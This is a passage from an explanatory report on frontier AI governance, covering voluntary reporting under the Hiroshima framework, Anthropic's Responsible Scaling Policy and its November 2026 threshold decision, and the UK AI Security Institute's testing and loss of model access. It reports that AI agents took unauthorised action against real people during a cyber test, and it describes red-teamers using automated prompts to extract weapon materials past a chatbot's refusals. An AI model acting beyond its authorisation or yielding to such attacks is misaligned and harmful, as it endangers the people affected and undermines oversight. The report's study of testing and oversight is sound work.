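Another drawback of links is that the linked pages can change. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the part of the Hub that most of the answers cite, now refers to the company's compliance with SB 53, a California law passed months after the submission. Readers who follow the links today will therefore find a description of Anthropic's current policies, and the submission does not show how they differ from those of April 2025.

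### What unverified reports are worth

These two submissions are fairly typical. Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports filed by late November 2025 and found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Organisations described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores, and most didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were piloting. The reports ranged from nine to 60 pages, and Bogen and colleagues list 10 for Anthropic, 28 for Google, 30 for OpenAI and 60 for Microsoft.

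The companies are only partly to blame, because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which invites a yes and a sentence or two about policy. Developers under heavy public scrutiny could have given the most detail, but the researchers found that some gave less and pointed to documents they had already published. This isn't always evasive, since a full system card contains far more than a summary could. But it defeats the purpose of a common form, which is to let readers compare companies without assembling the evidence themselves.

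The main argument for the framework is that it allows comparison across countries. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's science director, argued that voluntary reporting gives companies "common reference points" and can reduce regulatory fragmentation (OECD, 2025). The first round supports this only weakly, because the reports differ in scope and perspective, and comparing them reveals little about whose testing is better. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on specific models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers.

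Version 2.0 should help because its tick-boxes and separate roles make the answers easier to count, though no easier to check. A developer that spent an afternoon on red-teaming can presumably tick the same box as one that spent three months, and only the free text would show the difference. Companies may not want much more comparison than this. Some participants objected when University of Tokyo researchers interviewed them about the first round and proposed scoring the reports.

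A stronger argument for the framework is that reporting takes little effort. Companies that already comply with European rules have done much of the work and can reuse their evidence. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and code of practice and found that 80% of the questions concern matters that the European rules also cover. Of those, 58% align strongly or partly, or a little under half of all the questions. Organisations also told Bogen and colleagues that filling in the form had helped them to find gaps and settle who was responsible for what, and the public gets to see some of what would otherwise go only to a regulator.

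Supporters also hope that voluntary reports will lead to firmer standards. That is plausible for general risk management, where the OECD can already see which practices are common, but less so for tests of dangerous capabilities. Few organisations run those tests, and the new participants are mainly from other parts of the industry. A transport operator's report, for example, won't help anyone decide how to test whether a model can design a pathogen. CAIDP welcomed the first reports as a step towards accountability, but in June 2025 it urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law, which the G7 has not done.

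A company loses nothing by not reporting. Of the seventeen organisations on the task force that helped to develop the framework, fewer than half had submitted a report by the time of the Brookings study. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could consider good reports when choosing suppliers, partners and projects to fund. They also want each report to state which parts an outsider has audited, who did it, when, and what they found. Neither change would need a new law, and purchasing departments would have a reason to read the reports.

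## How a company's test result is meant to trigger action

The Hiroshima code leaves each company to decide how to respond to a bad test result after getting one. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a group of companies promised to decide on their responses in advance and publish them.

### The promise at Seoul

Sixteen companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that other organisations had joined by February 2025.

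Each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models, according to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields. The framework would set out the thresholds at which risks become "intolerable" unless reduced, and the steps the company would take to stay below those thresholds. If those steps couldn't keep the risk low enough, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Details of the thresholds were due before the Paris summit in February 2025.

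The promise not to proceed is firmer than anything governments had agreed on testing because it ties a test result to a consequence, which ministers at the same summit only planned to do. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has reached them. A company that counted only a near-certain pandemic as "intolerable" could release models for years without breaking the promise.

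### From a threat to a decision

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Automated research is a useful example because Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met that threshold.

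A framework starts with a threat scenario, an account of how a model could contribute to a disaster. In one scenario in Anthropic's policy, AI systems take over the work of large teams of top researchers, and rapid progress in fields such as weapons or robotics upsets the balance of power between countries. For now, Anthropic's evaluations for this scenario cover only AI research, which it considers easier to assess and closer to current systems' strengths. Faster AI research could also bring on the policy's other dangers very quickly.

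The capability threshold turns this scenario into something a company can look for. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It will also consider it met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has three conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
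- It must be plausible that automation, and not extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of normal progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year a developer triples its computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years give 9 × 9, so the threshold would be an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold one. In general, if normal progress multiplies this "effective" computing power by *g* each year, the threshold is *g*². Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

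The next step is an early-warning test. Anthropic has published a cutoff for this step but no fixed test, because it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will be decisive. Its 2023 policy named placeholder tasks for testing autonomy, each of which would take an expert two to eight hours, but the company had replaced them by October 2024. A single test could not measure a change in pace anyway, because researchers have to score successive models and see whether the scores are rising faster than before. By then, the research that produced those models is over.

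A safety margin allows for this delay, and for models that improve between tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a sixfold "buffer", so that a test would give warning well before a model was large enough to reach the threshold. The company dropped the number in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how big the buffer should be. In a review of its record, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic elicitation techniques, such as allowing the model several attempts. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

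The word "expect" now partly replaces the buffer, since it lets Anthropic act on a forecast before the acceleration shows up in its data. But the margin a forecast provides has no stated size, and an outsider can't check whether it is large enough.

For the automated research threshold, Anthropic plans these safeguards:

- ambitious research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers
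- "eyes on everything", meaning logs of all critical AI development, which AI searches for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or by AI systems
- systematic tests of the behaviour and inclinations of Claude, its family of models
- internal red-teaming that finds jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bug bounty programs (which pay outsiders for finding flaws) put together
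- reports on all of this, with at least one outside reviewer

Some of this work was under way before the company reached the threshold. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met its goal for red-teaming on chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding, and it writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that even a group backed by a leading state could not use the model, or a stolen copy, to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The developer should be able to argue the same about its own employees, including its chief executive.

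The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether to proceed. They judge whether the risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The company needs the approval of the board and trust only when its case for proceeding relies heavily on the claim that it adds little to the risk other developers already create.

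Anthropic makes its disclosures in a risk report every three to six months. At least 200 employees see the full text. The public gets a redacted version, and the company must disclose that each redaction exists. Outside review is compulsory if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the automated research threshold. Anthropic's own judgment therefore helps determine whether outside review is compulsory, although the trust can also request one.

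### How the frameworks scored

Other companies' frameworks tend to be vaguer than Anthropic's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

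The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54% overall, which is the score a company would get if it adopted the group's best practice on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding and modelling risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: tolerances and thresholds | 17% | 39% |

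A company that copied the best of its peers' practices throughout analysis and evaluation would still score only 39% in that area. This is the most troubling result for anyone relying on the Seoul promise, because the area includes the thresholds. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable definition.

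Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers not yet identified. For loss of control over AI systems, they typically described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards. Most used phrases such as "may consider" when describing major steps like pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, and a developer may do more or less than its document promises, so low scores don't prove that the companies test badly. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. All of them worked at the non-profit SaferAI, and three had co-written the earlier proposal that their ideal came from, so another team might well have chosen different criteria. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The gap between the median and the peer ceiling is harder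 to excuse, because at least one company had already made each of the stronger commitments.

### Revisions and rivals

Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They warn that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. Anthropic publishes such a record, which makes its retreats easier to trace than most companies'.

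In 2023 Anthropic grouped its safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs) and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It dropped that promise in March 2025, saying that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, after tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had not published the detailed "warning sign evaluations" for ASL-4 that it had originally promised. Anthropic replied that its policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4 and that the 2023 version was outdated. The same month, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. Its reason was that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards,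 not from a few employees stealing the model.

In February 2026, Anthropic made a much bigger change to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dropping its pledge to pause development when safety research fell too far behind. Under the previous version, the company could deploy a model only if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

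Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's remaining promise to delay depends on its competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which may be the most likely situation.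 Anthropic has written that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where no commitment applies, but it has not promised to do so.

This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which, at least in Freshfields' summary, contain no exception for when rivals are careless. The company could perhaps treat a risk as tolerable if others would impose it anyway, but every developer can make that argument about the others. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers already measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry.

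Supporters of the rewrite think it merely made an existing exception visible. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post defending it, Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. In its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to promises a company wouldn't keep. It liked the new risk reports, though these still rely largely on self-reporting, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

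The rewrite also changed what counts as a warning. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It published the rewrite two weeks later. The current policy has no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

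### Anthropic's decision of November 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on automated research. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company reported that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", just under the threshold.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It thought that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by that date, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not. METR also thought that the public report understated the acceleration. It calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, so "less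 than a factor of 2" was true, but few readers would have guessed that the number was so close to 2.

In its earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support the claim that this risk was very low.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its changing position appeared in its filings with the US securities regulator. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall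 pace of progress and the models it expected to build, not by what its current models had shown. These two statements can both be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second a trend.

There is a good case for basing the decision on a forecast, because Anthropic's benchmark scores describe past research and a company that waited for conclusive data would act too late. Declaring the threshold met also brought unwelcome attention to a company about to list its shares, so the forecast is less likely to have been self-serving. But companies have legal reasons to warn investors about risks, so the filing isn't clear evidence that the safety policy worked. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page two days later.

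Outsiders also cannot check the forecast. The filing did not specify which future models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. The company had also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

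The filing left the consequences open too, because Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day wait before the company uses any new frontier model to improve later ones. In the same post he recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic had also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no safety incident prompted the training delay.

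These measures are more drastic than the safeguards the policy lists for this threshold, which do not include a waiting period or a pause. Anthropic may have chosen them partly because it had met the threshold, but the policy did not require them. A different chief executive could have responded to the same forecast with only the listed safeguards and still complied.

### Who may interpret a threshold

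Under the policy, the company interprets its own threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" and proposes changes to the policy with the chief executive. The board approves those changes after consulting the trust.

Applying the threshold requires judgement, because it contains words such as "plausible", "substantially" and "likely". Anthropic's staff know far more about its research than any outsider. But the company has rewritten the definition as well as applying it. In April 2026 it clarified that the doubling referred to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases in which AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace stays constant. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue rather than accelerate.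 That is a fair argument, but the new wording took effect one week before 15 July, when METR thinks the company may already have been over the threshold.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to make this kind of adjustment. He predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically hasn't. If he is right, outsiders learn little from a threshold beyond what the company's leaders already think. He would like developers to honour their thresholds even when they believe a particular crossing shouldn't count.

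Outsiders can judge whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its policy, but their judgment does not bind the company. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who compared her colleagues' findings with the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold before the company announced its own decision. Even a formal outside review leads only to published comments, after which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide.

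Anthropic doesn't defend this arrangement as ideal. It writes that the best approach would probably be for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. That would also address the problem of careless rivals, since everyone would be held to the same standard. Until then, a law like California's can hold companies to their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A company that can interpret and rewrite its own threshold will also seldom have to admit to a violation.

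## How government institutes test models, and who gives them access

A government that tests models itself doesn't have to rely on a developer's account of them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models for longer than most government institutes. But it cannot approve or block a release, and it gets access to a model before release only if the developer agrees.

### Origins, money and agreements

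When the institute's chair joined the British government in June 2023, the science and technology department employed only one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute had also tested one frontier model before release and made its evaluation software, Inspect, publicly available.

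The institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name on 14 February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud. In a statement recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), he added that the team's work does not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias". The institute's work seems to have changed little. AISI was already concentrating on weapons and hacking in 2024, and since the name change it has continued to study how chatbots persuade people and whether users become emotionally dependent on them.

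Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story, reports that CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. That implies AISI gets about $80 million a year.

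The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) receives models under voluntary agreements with the major developers, The Indian Express reported. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards in May 2026. No British law requires developers to give AISI access to their models.

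### A test from start to finish

The AI Security Institute (AISI) mostly chooses models that are likely to match or beat the best existing ones, then negotiates access. According to an October 2024 account of its methods, AISI asks developers for the version that customers will use and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further, and talk regularly with the company's own testers.

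AISI may ask a developer not to log its tests, presumably because a company that kept the questions could train a later model on them. In return, AISI protects the company's secrets. Staff use one code name for each company and another for each exercise, and only people on a named list can see the details. AISI tightened its testing security again in autumn 2026, after AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a cyber test.

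AISI chooses what to test by working out how a model's abilities could lead to harm. If the worry is an attack on a power grid, for example, testers need to know which programming skills the attacker would lack and a model could supply. A government body has an advantage here because detailed accounts of such attacks often depend on secret information about potential attackers. The tests also have to cover every step towards the harm. AISI found that a model's performance varies greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

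AISI then writes tasks that match the attacker. If the danger comes from beginners, the prompts should read like a beginner's, and testers can take them from recordings of novices using AI. Where AISI substitutes harmless tasks for dangerous ones, it asks experts whether success at them indicates the dangerous ability. It also gives many of the tasks to people to set a baseline. Specialists with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on its biology questions.

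Before a model arrives, AISI writes down its methods, scoring rules and the kind of headline statements it expects to make, and has the plan reviewed. It calls this "preregistration", a term from medical trials. The main purpose is to save time during the test, but a fixed plan also makes it harder for testers to choose a flattering or alarming measure after seeing the scores.

Once they have the model, testers begin elicitation, adjusting their prompts and tools to draw out what it can do. They do this on one set of tasks and keep a separate set for the test, because tuning on the test questions would make the model look more capable than it is. Underestimating the model is the more worrying error, and AISI acknowledged that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much capability as a determined attacker might.

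Testers run quick automated tests first, then move to slower expert work if the results are surprising. Programs score the hacking tasks. For open questions, another language model marks the answers against a rubric that experts wrote, and AISI compares a sample of those marks with human ones. Testers may also give partial credit for a task that no model can yet finish, to see how close models are getting.

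Safeguard tests are sustained attempts to get past a model's refusals. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a New York Times feature, describes how AISI's red team asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. The chatbot refused, so the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a list of materials and instructions.

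AISI reports its findings to the developer, ideally before launch, so that the company can fix the problems the testers found. It also informs ministers. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AISI believed, but was not certain, that AI's abilities could exceed people's ability to control it.

The public learns much less about these tests than the government and AI companies do. For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It now publishes more evaluations of named models, but not a full list of what it tests. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, the minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary"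 on the matter (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### What deeper access and more time add

A tester with access to only the public chatbot can't easily tell whether the model is unable to explain how to make a nerve agent or is able to but refuses. A tester who also has the helpful-only version can compare the two and see how much the safeguards limit the model's answers.

Testers who are allowed to train the model further can imitate a more capable attacker, who might specialise the model with a few hundred examples. Contact with the company's engineers also helps, because they know which prompts and tools get the best performance from the model, and AISI can compare its scores with their results. If AISI's score is far lower, the most likely explanation is that its elicitation was poor.

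According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and internal security information. The researchers' findings led to changes in Anthropic's defences.

Institutes need time with a model as much as they need access to it. AISI can run its automated tests in a few days, but checking and reporting the results brings the total to one or two weeks. If a developer hands over a model three days before launch, AISI will probably finish its report after customers have the model.

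A short test can also give false reassurance. AISI rates its automated tests as low in accuracy and warns against making strong claims based on them alone. The results of these tests determine whether slower testing by experts follows, so if the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, experts may never look for it. Even when experts do, they usually try each scenario only once.

Extra days would also give an agent more time on each task. AISI reported in 2026 that evaluators usually limit the computing power an agent may use, and that raising the limit changes which tasks the agent can solve and how fast the field seems to be advancing. AISI has considered working around short testing windows by testing an earlier, similar model while the final one is still in training, but nobody has settled how similar the two models need to be.

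### A simulated attack in April 2026

AISI, for example, tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that only selected partners could use, on a simulated computer network where a complete attack took 32 steps. The model finished the attack in three of ten attempts and was the first model to do so, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks.

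A long chain of steps is much harder than a single puzzle because errors accumulate. Suppose every step is equally hard and one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would complete all 32 steps in only about 3% of attempts (0.9 to the power of 32). To finish 30% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 96% of the time. In real attacks, steps differ in difficulty and an agent can often try again, but the calculation shows why a modest gain in reliability at each step can look like a sudden leap in capability.

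Three successes in ten attempts prove that the model can do the task, but they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Tests on a simulated network also can't establish how the model would perform against a particular company's defences.

AISI also tests open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 it reported that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. So when AISI finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, it may have only a few months before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

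### Two years of results

In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* combined results from more than 30 models. AISI normally gave each model ten attempts at each task and tracked the best score to date.

| What AISI measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Success at apprentice-level hacking tasks | Just over 10% in early 2024 | 50% in 2025 |
| Length of hacking task a model completes half the time, in expert working time | Under ten minutes in early 2023 | Over an hour in mid-2025 |
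| Success at software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% in mid-2025 |
| Success at simplified self-replication tasks | 5% in 2023 | 60% in 2025 |

The length of hacking tasks that models could complete had been doubling about every eight months, but AISI reported in May 2026 that it was doubling every few months and that recent models had exceeded the earlier trend.

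In biology and chemistry, models passed the expert baseline on open questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. In a more telling test, people without scientific training tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable one, compared with those who had only the internet (the plausible range was 2.8 to 7.9). The difference in success rates is smaller than this ratio of odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. A novice would also still have to carry out the protocol in a laboratory.

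Safeguards improved, but unevenly. Experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's protections against certain malicious requests as they did for a model released six months earlier. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

AISI combined the results to show trends and did not rank developers. This protects sensitive details and may help keep developers cooperative. But a hospital or bank choosing between suppliers can't tell from the figures which has the weakest safeguards.

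### The network of institutes

AISI signed an agreement with the American institute in April 2024 and proposed an international network in May, hoping that countries could divide the work and that companies would find it simpler to deal with them. Before the end of the year, AISI and the American institute jointly tested one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

The network launched in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It too has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

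The members' joint exercises have mainly been about how to test models. The first, in 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that every institute could get without asking permission. In a later exercise, led by Singapore and covering ten languages, safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, so a good result in English may not hold in other languages. People also still needed to check the automated grading. A third exercise, published in July 2025, examined fraud, cyber threats and leaks of sensitive information involving AI agents.

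Results from different laboratories are hard to compare even when the language and the model are the same. One institute may let an agent work for an hour and another for a day, and AISI's findings on computing power suggest that the second will report a more capable model. Different prompts, tools and graders also make results harder to compare. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold without either making a mistake. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue working on common practice and its members' unsettled questions.

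### How Britain lost access in September 2026

The American government had begun to control access to American models before AISI lost access to any of them. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the government cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. It lifted the restriction on Fable 5 in July. Ten days before the cutoff, an executive order had set out a voluntary arrangement for the government to preview certain models before any other partner, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

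A House of Commons committee warned in July that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received it. Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, asked AISI to meet his committee and to reply by 15 September.

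AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, replied in a letter that ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes. He wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which was evidence that access continued. He also wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He may have intended this as reassurance, but it meant that a tester's nationality now mattered more than its record.

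On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two more GPT-6 models. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their newest models with AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an American official explained that the developers were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The official's claim is hard to reconcile with earlier practice, unless the American government had always finished its tests before AISI got access.

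The delay the White House had requested can have much the same effect as a ban. If the American review lasts until launch day, AISI can still find faults, but the company cannot fix them before customers have the model.

The White House had reversed its decision by 11 October, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, then announced that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so outsiders couldn't tell whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Narayan said he was very confident about future testing, but added that anyone who relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

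### Testing by consent

Access had been a problem from the start. In 2024 a different Commons committee found that AISI could not get access to some developers' models, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The committee thought this broke the agreement made at Bletchley and wanted the next government to name the companies responsible. But the published Bletchley statement contained no promise of access, and by January 2026 ministers were declining to discuss which models AISI had. If the government does not disclose refusals, a company can withhold access without risking even its reputation.

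The events of September exposed a further weakness. A developer may be willing to share a model and still come under pressure from its own government. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects more such pressure. TNW quotes him calling any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". He argues that the US government sees its lead in AI as a security asset and could come to see a British-led network of institutes as foreigners trying to govern American technology.

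Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. MPs took a similar view in November 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

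A British law would be of limited help because, as the committee notes, most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond its reach. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that condition would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to anyone in Britain. A developer could also respond to a strict rule by launching in Britain last.

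There is also a case for keeping access voluntary, because much of what AISI finds useful would be hard to require by law. A regulator can order a company to deliver a model, but an order is a poor way to get an engineer to explain which part of a safeguard worries them. If AISI could fine the company, the company's lawyers would probably want to approve every conversation. The Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes an earlier government plan to give AISI a legal basis that would strengthen its voluntary role. The depth of Anthropic's cooperation in 2025 supports this approach, though nobody can say how the company would have treated an AISI with legal powers.

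MPs now want to separate technical expertise from enforcement. Under the plan summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a new regulator could require independent checks and delay or prohibit a release, while AISI would remain the technical expert. This might preserve some of developers' trust in AISI. But AISI's evidence would inform the limits the regulator enforced, so developers might become as guarded with AISI's scientists as with the regulator.

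AISI has no legal powers, so its main attraction for developers is its skill. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks it has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, so a company that bypasses AISI gives up some of the best outside testing it could get. This gives developers a good reason to consent to testing, but it may not persuade a White House that wants to see the model first.

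## Federal testing in the United States

In September 2026, the White House asked to see American models before Britain saw them, but no law entitled it to see them. American developers have had a federal duty to report their test results only once, for less than fifteen months. Since that duty ended, the government has relied on agreements, requests and, in one case, export controls.

### From a duty to report to an agreement to share

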